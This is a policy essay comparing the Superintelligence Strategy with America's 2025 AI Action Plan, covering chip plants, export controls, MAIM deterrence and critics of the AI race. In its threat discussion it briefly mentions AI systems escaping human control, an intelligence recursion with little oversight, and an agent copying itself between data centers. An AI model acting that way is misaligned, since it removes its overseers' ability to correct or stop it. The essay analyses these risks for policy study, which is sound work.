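# The Superintelligence Strategy's competitiveness proposals compared with America's AI Action Plan

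## The two documents and how they can be compared

Two documents published in 2025 set out how the United States might compete in artificial intelligence. *Superintelligence Strategy* (the Strategy), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, appeared in March. It proposes measures to strengthen a country's economy and armed forces, along with efforts to deter rival states from a bid for AI supremacy and to keep dangerous AI out of terrorists' hands. In July the White House published "Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan", a program of work for federal agencies. The two documents overlap considerably, including on chip factories and the military's use of AI, but they start from different ideas of what the competition is for. Did Washington adopt the Strategy's competitive measures but not the other two parts? Answering that requires comparing the documents measure by measure,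 while considering what kind of document each one is and what counts as adoption.

### A paper by three private authors

Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google. When the paper came out, Wang was running Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers. The Strategy has no legal force. It mostly advises "states" in general, and the immigration passage is the main one about the United States alone.

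Superintelligence Strategy defines superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. It identifies three dangers on the way there: states that use AI to dominate their rivals, terrorists who use it to build weapons, and AI systems that escape human control. In response, it proposes deterrence, nonproliferation, and competitiveness. Deterrence relies on what the paper calls mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which rivals sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance. Nonproliferation means keeping AI chips and dangerous models from "rogue actors", a term that covers terrorist groups and small pariah states but not China.

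The competitiveness chapter also carries the least weight. At the end of the chapter on deterrence, Hendrycks and colleagues tell readers that the paper's principal idea is now complete and that they could skip to the conclusion. Comparing only the competitiveness chapter with American policy therefore means using a part of the paper that Hendrycks and colleagues considered optional.

Superintelligence Strategy says in its appendix that it does not advocate attacks on other countries' AI facilities, but describes a standoff that may soon exist between major powers. Some of its deterrence chapter is therefore analysis, which a government can believe or disbelieve but can't really adopt. The competitiveness chapter is easier to compare with the Action Plan because nearly all of it proposes actions a government could take.

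### A plan for federal agencies

President Trump's executive order of 23 January 2025, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", gave his advisers 180 days to produce the Action Plan. *Trump's Plan for AI*, a summary by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), names three authors: Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy; David Sacks, the President's special advisor for AI and crypto; and Marco Rubio, the Secretary of State, in his second role as national security adviser. The Wikipedia entry *AI Action Plan* identifies Dean Ball, then an adviser in Kratsios's office, as the primary staff drafter.

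The Action Plan has 23 pages and three parts, called pillars. "Accelerate AI Innovation" has fifteen headings, on deregulation, research, and the use of AI in business, government and the armed forces. "Build American AI Infrastructure" has eight, mainly on data centers, electricity, chip plants and cybersecurity. "Lead in International AI Diplomacy and Security" has seven, on exports, export controls and the testing of models for national security risks. Each heading has a short statement of the problem followed by recommended actions, most with a named lead agency. No single pillar covers the Strategy's competitive measures, so a reader has to look for them in all three.

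Press coverage on the day America's AI Action Plan came out, such as Good Morning America's *Trump administration's new artificial intelligence plan focuses on deregulation, beating China* (2025), put the number of actions in it at over 90. Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), an audit by a Washington research institute, counts 103. That matches the number of bullet points in the copy of the plan in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in a database of AI policy documents. One of the 103 appears twice, word for word, under frontier model testing and under biosecurity.

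None of the Action Plan's proposals binds a company. Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio call them "policy recommendations" in their introduction, and the law firm McDermott Will & Emery, in *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"* (2025), called them nonbinding policy goals. CSET pointed out that the proposals use only tools that the federal government and its agencies have. Ball presented this as a deliberate choice. In *America's AI Action Plan*, a launch-day post on Hyperdimensional, he described steps that agencies could take over one to three years with existing funding and statutory authority.

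Other instruments do have legal force, and they differ in whom they apply to and how long they last. An executive order is a written directive from the President, usually to officials. It has legal effect only if it rests on the President's constitutional powers or on power delegated by Congress, and a later President can generally revoke it (Richards 2021, *Executive Orders*). Trump had already revoked President Biden's main order on AI, as the Action Plan's opening section notes.

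Proclamations are hard to distinguish legally from executive orders. They tend to address private parties, while orders address officials, but Richards found no clear substantive distinction apart from the title. The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Directives* (2019) describes ceremonial proclamations, such as Thanksgiving announcements, and substantive ones, which typically deal with international trade, national emergencies or federal land.

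Agency rules apply to companies directly. Congress delegates the power to write them. The Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* explains that an agency must normally give notice of a proposal and take public comments before it issues a final rule. A valid rule issued this way is as binding as a statute (Congressional Research Service, 2021). A statute must pass Congress and then either be signed by the President or survive a veto through a second vote. It is the most durable of these forms because no President can repeal one alone. Congress can also write the content of an executive order into a statute, which prevents the next President from revoking it alone.

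America's AI Action Plan recommends that agencies buy large language models only from developers whose systems are "free from top-down ideological bias". The recommendation was not binding by itself, but Trump signed an executive order on the subject the day the plan was released. It was one of three orders that put parts of the plan into effect; the others cover permits for data centers and exports of American AI. The order on language models affects only developers that want federal contracts.

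### Chips, data centers, licenses and weights

Much of the dispute over how to compete is about four things.

An AI chip, such as Nvidia's H100, is a processor built to do the huge number of parallel calculations that AI requires. Few companies can make chips good enough for the most advanced models, and the supply of these chips depends on factories in Taiwan. A data center is a building or group of buildings that houses AI chips and the power and cooling equipment they need. Developers train a leading model on tens of thousands of chips for months.

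Training produces a set of model weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, alter it and remove its safeguards without asking the developer. A model whose weights have been published is called an open-weight model, and the developer can't undo the release.

An export license is the government's permission to send a controlled product abroad. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues licenses for AI chips. Hendrycks and colleagues propose requiring sellers of high-end chips to identify the chips, the recipient and any transfers they intend to make later. Licensing suits chips better than model weights because chips are physical objects that officials can count and customs officers can stop, while weights are a computer file.

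### The yardstick

The Strategy's chapter on competitiveness comes down to six groups of measures:

1. Drone supply chains. States should secure their own supply of drones and parts, since many rely on Chinese manufacturers for key components. The authors want crisis hotlines and routine exchanges as well, because a mass of autonomous drones near a disputed border could set off a clash that nobody planned.
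2. AI in command systems and cyber offense. Armed forces should use AI to sort battlefield information for commanders and to carry out cyberattacks. Humans need not approve every low-level engagement, but they should explicitly approve severe or escalatory attacks.
3. Domestic chip plants. States should build factories for advanced AI chips on their own territory and use subsidies to cover the extra cost.
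4. Visas for AI scientists. The United States should create reliable immigration routes for these researchers and keep the matter separate from broader immigration reform and the southern border.
5. Legal duties for AI agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions such as using software or making purchases. Agents should take reasonable care not to harm the public, should not state what they know to be false, and should be loyal to the person they work for. An identifier should tie each agent to a legal entity with humans behind it.
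6. Political stability. Governments should use AI forecasts to make better decisions, and should prepare for rapid automation. Among the options are a tax on AI services with rebates, and a scheme that gives each citizen control over a share of computing power.

The proposals differ in importance, so counting how many Washington adopted would be misleading. Superintelligence Strategy identifies dependence on Taiwan's chips as the most important problem in its competitiveness chapter. It also pairs its military measures with safeguards, so a government that buys many drones but sets up no hotline has adopted only half of the proposal, arguably the easier half.

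Two large subjects are missing from the list. The Strategy does not propose building more data centers or building them faster, and it does not propose exporting an AI stack, which means chips, data centers, models and applications sold as one package. It discusses data centers under deterrence, as things a rival might attack, and advises building the large ones in remote places so that a strike would not endanger cities. Its discussion of chip exports focuses on licensing and smuggling.

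Both subjects are prominent in the Action Plan. Its infrastructure pillar opens with permits for data centers, and its international pillar opens with a program to sell the full AI stack to allies. Because the Strategy's list covers neither subject, a good part of the Action Plan can't be counted as following or departing from it. It is better to treat these measures as additions and ask whether they help or hurt the Strategy's other two aims.

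### How to grade a government

A measure counts as adopted when the federal government has given it legal force or money and public evidence shows that agencies are carrying out its main elements. It counts as partly adopted when the government pursues the aim but leaves out a main element, or when the measure has been set out in writing but not yet carried out. It counts as not addressed when no federal action deals with it, and as reversed when the government has acted against it, for example by making harder something the Strategy proposed to make easier.

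The grades reflect the government's whole record, not only the Action Plan. The plan covers one to three years, while Superintelligence Strategy looks ahead to the arrival of superintelligence and beyond, so a proposal's absence from the July 2025 plan is weak evidence that the government rejected it. For instance, CSET considered immigration the plan's most notable omission. Based on the plan alone, visas for AI scientists would be graded "not addressed", but any later order or rule on visas could move the grade in either direction.

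As of 27 August 2026, the Wilson Center judged that the administration had completed a public administrative output for seven of the Action Plan's 103 recommendations, partially implemented 54, and begun work on nine. The other 33 could not be publicly verified, but some of that work may be secret. The evidence behind these figures is mostly guidance, solicitations, task forces, and program announcements, which can be mistaken for results. The record was strongest where an agency could satisfy a recommendation by issuing a document, and weaker where success depended on construction, money from Congress, or agreement with companies and foreign governments.

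America's AI Action Plan recommended a "procurement toolbox" through which any agency could choose among AI models, and the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's purchasing office, has delivered one. Federal auditors found that four agencies, including the GSA, were not systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases, so it is still hard to say whether the toolbox improves what agencies buy. The plan also recommended a financial market where startups and academics could buy computing power without long contracts, but a year later the Wilson Center found no such federal market.

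Even when Washington has adopted a measure in full, that doesn't show it was borrowed from the Strategy. The July plan could have drawn on the Strategy, which came out in March, after the January order and months before the plan. But more than 10,000 people and organizations answered the government's request for ideas, and CSET traced many of the plan's recommendations to those responses. Ball credited federal agencies and the public commenters. Showing influence would require a citation, a distinctive borrowed idea, or confirmation from a drafter. The plan's wording doesn't suggest influence, since neither "superintelligence" nor "deterrence" appears in its three pillars.

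Proposals that appear in both documents often have an older common source. For example, both favor chip plants on American soil, which Congress had already voted to subsidize in the CHIPS Act of 2022. The Strategy refers to that law when it estimates that China spends the equivalent of one CHIPS Act on its own industry every year.

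## Why the Strategy's authors tie competition to deterrence

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to compete hard over AI without any state winning outright. They expect a serious attempt to win would provoke sabotage and, if it went ahead anyway, could end with nobody in control of the result. Their competitiveness chapter covers chip plants and drones, which states can safely compete over once none of them is trying for total dominance.

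Hendrycks defended this view in September 2025 in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, an essay he wrote with Adam Khoja, a researcher at his center. They answer the main critics of MAIM and fill in several steps of the argument.

### Why rivals fear both success and failure

A country that built superintelligence first and kept control of it could use it as an enormous staff of superhuman scientists and engineers to develop weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja mention missile defenses, new kinds of drones and highly destructive cyberweapons, but they worry more about speed than about any single weapon, because the leading country could field each new weapon before its rivals could counter the last one.

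The worst case for a rival is that another country's superintelligence makes its nuclear missiles useless as a deterrent. Nuclear powers avoid attacking one another largely because they expect to be destroyed in return, and a country that no longer expected this could dictate terms to the rest. Superintelligence Strategy calls this a strategic monopoly. Hendrycks concedes that overcoming nuclear deterrence would be very difficult, but a rival government still has to decide whether to bet its survival on no one managing it. Promises won't help much. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that Russia would take little comfort from an American assurance that American superintelligence was for peaceful use.

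If the country loses control of what it has built, it endangers everyone, including its allies. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, a summary from Hendrycks's own organization, presents the two cases as a dilemma in which rivals lose either way. The argument therefore applies to governments that disagree about whether superintelligence can be controlled. One that considers loss of control a fantasy should fear a rival's success, and one that considers superintelligence uncontrollable should fear the attempt, but both must believe that superintelligence is possible and fairly near.

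The Strategy expects either outcome to come about through an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do all the research and design their own successors. Without one, a decisive lead looks unlikely, because American and Chinese AI are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a country with fully automated research could turn those months into a gap no rival could close. Part of their evidence is that AI companies expect something similar, and they quote Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, who wrote that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". Company leaders have commercial reasons to talk this way, so the quotation is poor evidence that a recursion would work. It better supports the narrower point that Hendrycks and Khoja need, that a government can't base its security on the hope that these companies are wrong.

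### Why large projects are exposed

A threat of sabotage only deters if the target is vulnerable. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, leading AI projects are vulnerable in several ways. They need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centers so large and hot that a government can't easily put them underground. Security at most AI companies is weak against a well-resourced state. The supply chain for the best chips is fragile enough that a powerful state could block it for months or years. Hendrycks and Khoja say sabotage could range from covertly interfering with a model's training to physically damaging a data center.

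A government could fix some of this with enough time and money. But the effort would slow its own research, which is hard to accept for a country that thinks it is in a race. Rivals would also conclude from heavy protection that the project was going ahead whatever they did.

MAIM takes its name from mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff, but it relies on stopping a project before it succeeds rather than on punishment after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to American efforts against Iran's nuclear program. The state that carries out the sabotage doesn't need to survive a first strike, and its victim doesn't need to know who was responsible, because a project that is likely to be wrecked is a bad investment either way. Nuclear deterrence has had to work for generations, but MAIM only has to hold off a dangerous race for some years, until states can agree on something they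 can verify.

### Why restraint might follow

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, published a useful breakdown of the argument in IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. It takes the case of an American lead:

1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence.
2. China therefore sabotages American projects, or threatens to.
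3. The United States backs down rather than risk a world war.

If all three hold, the United States won't develop superintelligence on its own. Someone could accept this prediction and still find the situation appalling. IAPS separates it from the recommendation that both countries advance slowly together, each under threat of sabotage from the other, because this is the safest path. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang make both claims.

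The last premise is the hardest to support, since no government has faced this choice. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that a state would press on against a robust response, but they also argue that the threats would be useful if it did. Rivals could tie their strongest threats to an intelligence recursion, which would push the racing state toward less dangerous methods. That state would also have to divert resources from research to protection. If it ignored milder interference and refused to negotiate, other states would see that it was determined to keep racing. This is a weaker claim than deterrence, because the race would continue, though more slowly and visibly, but it doesn't depend on anyone backing down.

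Rivals also need some idea of where the line is. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing it at the recursion itself, and argue that states would have time to react because most projections have the recursion taking months to years to produce superintelligence. If it were faster, states would have to draw the line earlier. They don't think the line has to be exact. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. That example is weaker evidence than they suggest, since rivals have many other reasons to leave the grid alone.

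The Superintelligence Strategy says deterrence is unlikely to stay stable by itself. It calls on states to spell out in advance how they would escalate, build large data centers far from cities, and let rivals see enough of what goes on inside them. The hope is that the threat of sabotage would eventually give countries a reason to accept inspections and location verification, which uses chip features to show which country a chip is in. Critics dispute several of these steps, including whether rivals would notice an intelligence recursion, in which AI develops better AI, soon enough to stop it.

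### Three strategies the authors reject

One alternative, imposing no restrictions on developers, chips or models, would not stop terrorists. Deterrence works on governments because they have territory and power to lose, while a small group planning an attack with an engineered virus may have neither. The Strategy concludes that the only reliable approach is to keep the most dangerous capabilities out of such a group's hands, which requires some restrictions. A hands-off policy also does nothing about a company or state that starts a recursion.

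A voluntary halt fails because each side would gain by cheating and neither could be sure that the other had stopped. Hendrycks and Khoja expect wary rivals to refuse a halt unless there is a robust way to detect violations and shut them down. They object to the halt being voluntary. A halt backed by inspections and a credible threat of sabotage is close to what MAIM is supposed to make possible, so they are closer to supporters of a pause than their rejection of a voluntary halt suggests.

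The third alternative is for one state to try for a monopoly. In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that Congress fund a program like the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, to acquire artificial general intelligence. This is AI at least as capable as humans in every cognitive field.

The Superintelligence Strategy argues that a Manhattan Project for AI would fail to give the United States the decisive advantage it sought. The original Manhattan Project was hard to find, but a modern version would need data centers that rivals could easily detect and target, and publicly pursuing such an advantage would give them a reason to do so. The project would also struggle to find staff, because many researchers at American AI companies have backgrounds and family in rival countries, and many others would fail to get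 a security clearance. Keeping out a major power's spies would take so much time and money that the project might lose ground to competitors with looser security.

The Superintelligence Strategy settles on a medium level of control. Governments would go beyond a hands-off policy by tracking high-end chips, guarding the weights of the most capable models and having developers block dangerous uses. But AI development would continue, and several powers would have advanced AI, each able to stop another from pulling far ahead. The Strategy doesn't demand security good enough to keep out a superpower. It treats protection against terrorists and insiders as more important and much more achievable, and MAIM depends on great powers being able to see into and reach each other's projects.

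### The job left for competition

Under this arrangement countries still compete, but in ways their rivals can tolerate. Hendrycks and Khoja describe ordinary military imbalances as "costly but bearable", in contrast to sole possession of superintelligence. A country whose neighbor has better drones is worse off and will probably buy more drones, but it has no reason to think it's about to lose everything. Chip plants likewise make a country richer and less dependent on Taiwan without forcing anyone else to act within months.

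The Strategy includes a table that matches threats to responses. Simplified, it comes to this:

| Threat | What the authors fear | Part of the strategy that responds |
|---|---|---|
| Shifting basis of power | Economic and military strength comes to depend on AI, so countries that lack chips or AI-enabled weapons fall behind | Competitiveness |
| Superweapons | One state gains weapons that overcome nuclear deterrence | Deterrence |
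| Terrorism | Rogue actors use AI to make biological weapons or attack infrastructure | Nonproliferation |
| Unleashed agents | Someone releases a capable AI agent that nobody can control | Nonproliferation |
| Erosion of control | People hand more and more decisions to AI until they can't easily take them back | Competitiveness |
| Loss of control over an intelligence recursion | AI systems design their successors with little human oversight | Deterrence |

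Competitiveness addresses only two of these six threats, the two gradual ones. Chip plants, drones and skilled immigrants keep a country from falling behind as the basis of power shifts. Legal duties for AI agents and measures for political stability are meant to keep people in charge as the economy automates. A government that handles either threat badly will probably have years to notice and do better. The other four could each cause a catastrophe quickly, perhaps through a single event.

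A government that carried out only the Strategy's competitiveness chapter would have its own supply of chips if China invaded Taiwan, and a large fleet of drones that didn't depend on Chinese parts. If a rival began a recursion, the government's main option would be to start its own. If one of its own companies began a recursion, the duties on AI agents would cover how each agent treats the public and its client, but nothing in the chapter would require the company to stop. If a terrorist group stole the weights of a dangerous model, chip plants and work visas would not help.

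Ignoring deterrence would not have freed this government from it either. Rivals would still have feared its most advanced projects and might have sabotaged them, but without agreed signals or any way to check what the projects were for. Hendrycks and Khoja write that escalation among rational states is "unavoidable" if nobody puts cooperative measures in place. They add that a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of either disrupting its rivals' work or stealing their best models.

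The Center for AI Safety's advocacy arm, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, promoted the strategy's three parts together. In its *Statement on the Center for AI Safety's Superintelligence Strategy paper*, executive director Varun Krovi described the paper as "a call to action" and said policymakers must put the strategy into effect.

### Verdicts on the Action Plan

None of the three authors appears to have published a personal assessment of America's AI Action Plan as a whole. The closest thing is *AI Safety Newsletter #60*, which the Center for AI Safety published within days of the plan's release. Its assessment is probably close to that of Hendrycks, the center's director, but it doesn't carry his name.

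The center was pleasantly surprised by eight of the plan's headings or proposals, which it considered useful for safety and much better than expected from the administration's earlier rhetoric. They included research on how to understand and control AI models, government testing of leading models for national security risks, and stronger enforcement of chip export controls, including location verification. The center was fairly relaxed about open-weight models because the specific actions mostly give academic researchers access to resources, and academics are unlikely to build the most capable models.

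The center's main complaints were about the other two pillars, or something close to them. It wrote that the plan "forgoes AI nonproliferation", citing the program to sell the AI stack to allies. Dangerous capabilities could then reach malicious actors if the buyers' security was poor. "Forgoes" is too strong, because the center had just praised the plan's proposals on export enforcement and biosecurity, which are both nonproliferation measures in the Strategy's sense. The complaint is fairer as a warning about one program, and whether it holds depends on what security the United States requires of buyers.

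The center also objected to the plan's "zero-sum race narrative". Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio write as though the United States must either dominate AI or give up its benefits, and the center answered that electricity and the internet helped people far beyond the countries that led their development. It thought the real contest was over the balance of power with China, a contest the United States would have to manage as well as accelerate. That is close to the reasoning behind MAIM, but the center's assessment of the plan never mentions deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja's essay, published two months after the plan, doesn't discuss the plan at all.

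Wang had moved to Meta by July, and Fortune (2025) described him as its new chief AI officer and a massive bet by Mark Zuckerberg in the company's spending spree on superintelligence. In the White House's collection of endorsements, *Wide Acclaim for President Trump’s Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025), Meta's chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, called the plan "a bold step" toward the right regulatory environment for companies like his. Kaplan was speaking for a company that was investing hundreds of billions of dollars in American infrastructure, and his statement doesn't show whether Wang still thinks competition needs deterrence alongside it.

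## Why the administration aims to win the race outright

President Trump made dominance in AI official policy three days into his second term. Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), commits the United States "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Most of the order is about undoing the previous administration's AI policies. Trump's advisers had to review everything agencies had done under President Biden's October 2023 AI order, and agencies had to suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with the new goal. The White House budget office had 60 days to revise two Biden-era memos on how agencies use and buy AI.

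The order never mentions China, and it defines AI but not dominance. The Action Plan gives a better idea of what winning would look like. In it, Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio write that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and reap broad economic and military benefits. On that account, winning is largely a matter of market share, and they compare it to the space race. They are inconsistent about whether the United States is already ahead. Their first sentence says the country is racing "to achieve" dominance, but a few lines later its task is "to retain" it. Achieving dominance over a close rival could take much more than retaining a lead, which might only require keeping out of companies' way.

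Trump states the aim most ambitiously in the quotation that opens the Action Plan, where he calls it a national security imperative to achieve and maintain "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance".

### How the argument for winning works

The first premise is that AI will decide which countries are rich and strong. Kratsios and colleagues expect an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance all at once, and they want the armed forces to adopt AI aggressively to keep their global preeminence. In the White House (2025) announcement of the plan, Rubio called winning the race "non-negotiable". The military half of this premise is the stronger reason to win outright, because a country that came second would still get the new drugs and materials, perhaps a little later, but might not be able to defend itself.

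The second premise is that private companies will put America ahead. Executive Order 14179 credits free markets, research institutions and entrepreneurial spirit for America's position, and the Action Plan says government should create the conditions for companies to innovate. Neither document proposes a Manhattan Project for AI.

If the American lead comes from companies, anything that slows them down threatens it. Kratsios and colleagues respond to these obstacles with the slogan "Build, Baby, Build!" They write that American energy capacity has stagnated since the 1970s while China has rapidly built out its grid, and that environmental permits and other rules make it "almost impossible" to build chip factories, data centers and power plants in the United States fast enough.

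Regulation of AI itself is the other obstacle. Vice President JD Vance made this case at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, five months before the plan came out. *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (Nover, 2025) describes his vision as putting innovation above regulation and international accords. Vance argued that onerous rules would benefit companies already on top and paralyze a very promising technology. He also said America "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments tightening rules on American technology companies, according to CBS News' *Vance warns EU against AI overregulation at summit in Paris*.

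Despite the administration's case against rules, its own account of slow AI adoption implies that some standards would help the United States go faster. Kratsios and colleagues say the bottleneck keeping American business from getting more out of AI is slow adoption by large organizations, especially in health care. They blame distrust and complicated regulation, but also a lack of clear standards for governing AI and reducing its risks. The plan has the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) bring people together to write such standards, which companies would presumably follow by choice.

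The next step is to spread American technology abroad. Boston Global Forum's *Four Pillars Roundup* quotes Vance's claim in Paris that the United States already had every component of the AI stack, from chip design to applications. Kratsios and colleagues want to turn that advantage into "an enduring global alliance", partly by exporting the whole stack through a dedicated program. They call a failure to meet foreign demand "an unforced error", because those countries would buy from America's rivals instead. They make a similar case for open-weight models, which could become global standards in some areas of business and research.

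The administration doesn't explain why the lead would last once other countries had adopted American technology. Presumably a country that has built its data centers around American chips and trained its engineers on American software would find it expensive to switch. That is plausible for chips but less convincing for open-weight models, since a company can download an American one this year and a Chinese one the next.

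The last argument is that China will take the lead if America holds back. *Please Don't Win the AI Race*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes to AI companies and the administration the blunt view that losing would hand Beijing control of the world order. This is a critic's paraphrase, though the essay also quotes Trump saying that "America is going to win it". The Action Plan mostly takes the point for granted. It comes closest to arguing for it in its section on testing models, where Kratsios and colleagues write that dangers in leading American models are probably a preview of what foreign adversaries will have "in the near future". If that's right, slowing American companies down would deprive the United States of early warning, and the dangerous models would still arrive from elsewhere.

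This is a decent argument against stopping alone, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would accept much of it, since they also reject a voluntary halt. It doesn't apply to a halt that both countries could verify. It is also hard to reconcile with Trump's epigraph, because if adversaries will soon have what American companies have now, American dominance will be challenged more or less continuously.

### What China does when it is losing

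Trump writes in the Action Plan that AI could reshape the global balance of power, and he treats this as a reason to win the race. The Superintelligence Strategy similarly says that AI could rupture that balance and raise the odds of a great-power conflict. But Hendrycks and colleagues expect trouble from whoever is about to come second, and they conclude by urging a shift of attention from "winning the race to superintelligence" to deterrence.

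The disagreement is partly about how a losing rival behaves. In the Action Plan, rivals sell to America's friends, exploit American inventions, lobby standards bodies and attack computers. Kratsios and colleagues want military and intelligence data centers that can resist attacks by the most capable states, but they want this because the centers will handle some of the government's most sensitive data. They don't consider that China might attack a commercial data center because it feared what the company inside was about to finish.

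The Soviet Union could tolerate losing the race to the Moon because it kept its nuclear missiles. If the AI race is similar, losing would leave China annoyed and poorer than it might have been, and the Strategy's account of sabotage would be much less convincing. The Action Plan is easiest to defend on this reading, because selling more chips and approving more power plants over one to three years hardly amounts to a bid for strategic monopoly.

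China might not assume that "unchallenged" refers only to market share, since it can't verify this. The administration has also left the pace of AI development to companies, some of which are trying to automate AI research. One of them could start an intelligence recursion under a policy meant only to help American business grow. China would then face the threat that Hendrycks and Khoja describe, even if no one in the White House had decided to create it.

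One proposal in the Action Plan would still be useful for deterrence. Intelligence agencies and several civilian offices would collect and share intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects that may affect national security. A government can't threaten to sabotage a project it doesn't know about. But Kratsios and colleagues list this proposal under AI adoption and don't say what the government should do if it finds something alarming.

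### How well the "hands-off" label fits

Hendrycks and colleagues say supporters of a "hands-off" strategy oppose even mandatory testing of models for weapons capabilities, would sell chips to adversaries, and want developers to keep publishing the weights of advanced American models. Some of the administration's positions match this description, and others contradict it.

The fit is closest for developers. Axios' *White House releases AI action plan* (2025) described the plan as giving industry "the green light to move as rapidly as it wants", and none of the plan's recommendations would require a company to test a model before release or to stop training one that looked dangerous. The plan does call for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, to work with developers to test whether leading models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical,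 biological and nuclear weapons. According to the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a briefing paper for a hearing, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CAISI to set up voluntary agreements with AI companies.

Research on understanding and controlling AI doesn't restrict developers either, but someone who thought AI posed no serious danger would have little reason to pay for it. Kratsios and colleagues admit that experts often can't explain why a model produced a particular output. They say this unpredictability makes AI hard to use in defense, where lives are at stake, so they propose a research program led by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's research arm. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang worry about losing control of AI altogether, and the same research could help with that too.

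The plan's incident response measures aim to limit the damage to critical services when an AI system fails. Kratsios and colleagues want AI added to the playbooks that agencies follow after a cyberattack, and they want response teams to have suitable standards and equipment. These measures would help a power company whose software had gone wrong, but they would do much less about an agent that was copying itself between data centers.

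The label fits fairly well for models. America's AI Action Plan leaves the decision to publish weights to the developer and calls for the government to encourage open models. It also calls for the Pentagon and other agencies to help companies guard against theft by hackers and insiders. But it offers no way to stop a company from publishing the weights of a dangerous model.

America's AI Action Plan calls for strict government control of chip exports to deny advanced computing power to foreign adversaries. Officials would explore location verification, work with intelligence agencies to find smuggling routes, and add controls on components of chipmaking machines. If allies filled the gap with their own exports, Washington could use tariffs against them, or the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends American controls to certain goods made abroad with American technology. Vance had promised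 much the same in Paris, where The American Bazaar reported that he pledged to protect American AI and chips from theft and to block authoritarian governments from turning AI against other nations. The administration's later decision to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China was far more hands-off than anything Vance or the plan proposed about chips.

Biosecurity is the hardest case to classify. America's AI Action Plan would require every institution that receives federal research money to get its synthetic DNA from suppliers that check both the sequence and the customer. The plan calls for enforcement and says voluntary promises aren't enough, which is firmer than anything it asks of AI companies. The reasoning is sound enough, since a terrorist with a helpful chatbot still needs the physical material, and officials can police DNA orders without slowing AI research. But the rule would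 miss a private laboratory that takes no federal money, and it would do nothing about AI-assisted hacking, for which the attacker only needs a computer. Superintelligence Strategy calls for safeguards on the model as well.

The administration proposed a hands-off approach to American developers, but its stated policy toward China was not hands-off. Its goal is closer to another strategy that the Superintelligence Strategy rejects, in which one state tries to put itself beyond challenge. The administration hopes to achieve this without a Manhattan Project, by letting American companies develop AI with few restrictions.

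### The approach in 2026

The argument barely changed in the plan's first six months. In a December executive order, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump again promised "dominance across many domains" and accused Biden of trying to "paralyze this industry".

On 14 January 2026, Kratsios was the only witness at a House subcommittee hearing on the plan. The House Science Committee wanted to discuss which recommendations mattered most, what might hold them up, and which laws Congress should pass to support them. None of its questions was about whether dominance was the right goal or how China might react to it. Its briefing paper shows that the government was doing more than removing barriers. The National Science Foundation, which pays for much of the country's basic research, had offered up to $100 million for a network of remotely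 operated laboratories. It had also committed $75 million to open AI models for science, with another $77 million from Nvidia.

The safety measures were less firmly established. CAISI began under Biden in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Lutnick renamed and restructured it in June 2025, and a later commerce secretary could presumably do the same. The House Science Committee approved a bill to authorize a similar center in 2024, and it approved one on DNA screening standards in both 2024 and 2025, but committee approval doesn't make a bill law. In September 2026, Trump asked more of developers than the plan had, through a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors.

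## Critics who want fewer chips sold and critics who want a slower race

Two other camps disagree with both the administration and the Strategy. One accepts the race but holds that America's lead depends on keeping advanced chips out of China, so every sale to China reduces that lead. The other thinks the race is dangerous in itself, because it pushes developers to build AI faster than they can learn to control it. The two views are compatible, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, holds both.

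### The case for denying China chips

China has plenty of engineers and is building power plants quickly. Washington can't do much about either, but it can stop Nvidia from shipping chips to China. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap.

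Anthropic developed the argument in a May 2026 paper with two scenarios for 2028. The company considers computing power the most important ingredient in a leading model, and says democracies already have far more of it because of inventive companies and bipartisan export controls. It concludes that America's main task is to avoid squandering this advantage. The Decoder reported one of the estimates behind this view, that Huawei, the Chinese chip designer, will have 4% of Nvidia's computing capacity in 2026 and 2% in 2027. If that's roughly right, China won't soon be able to replace American chips with its own.

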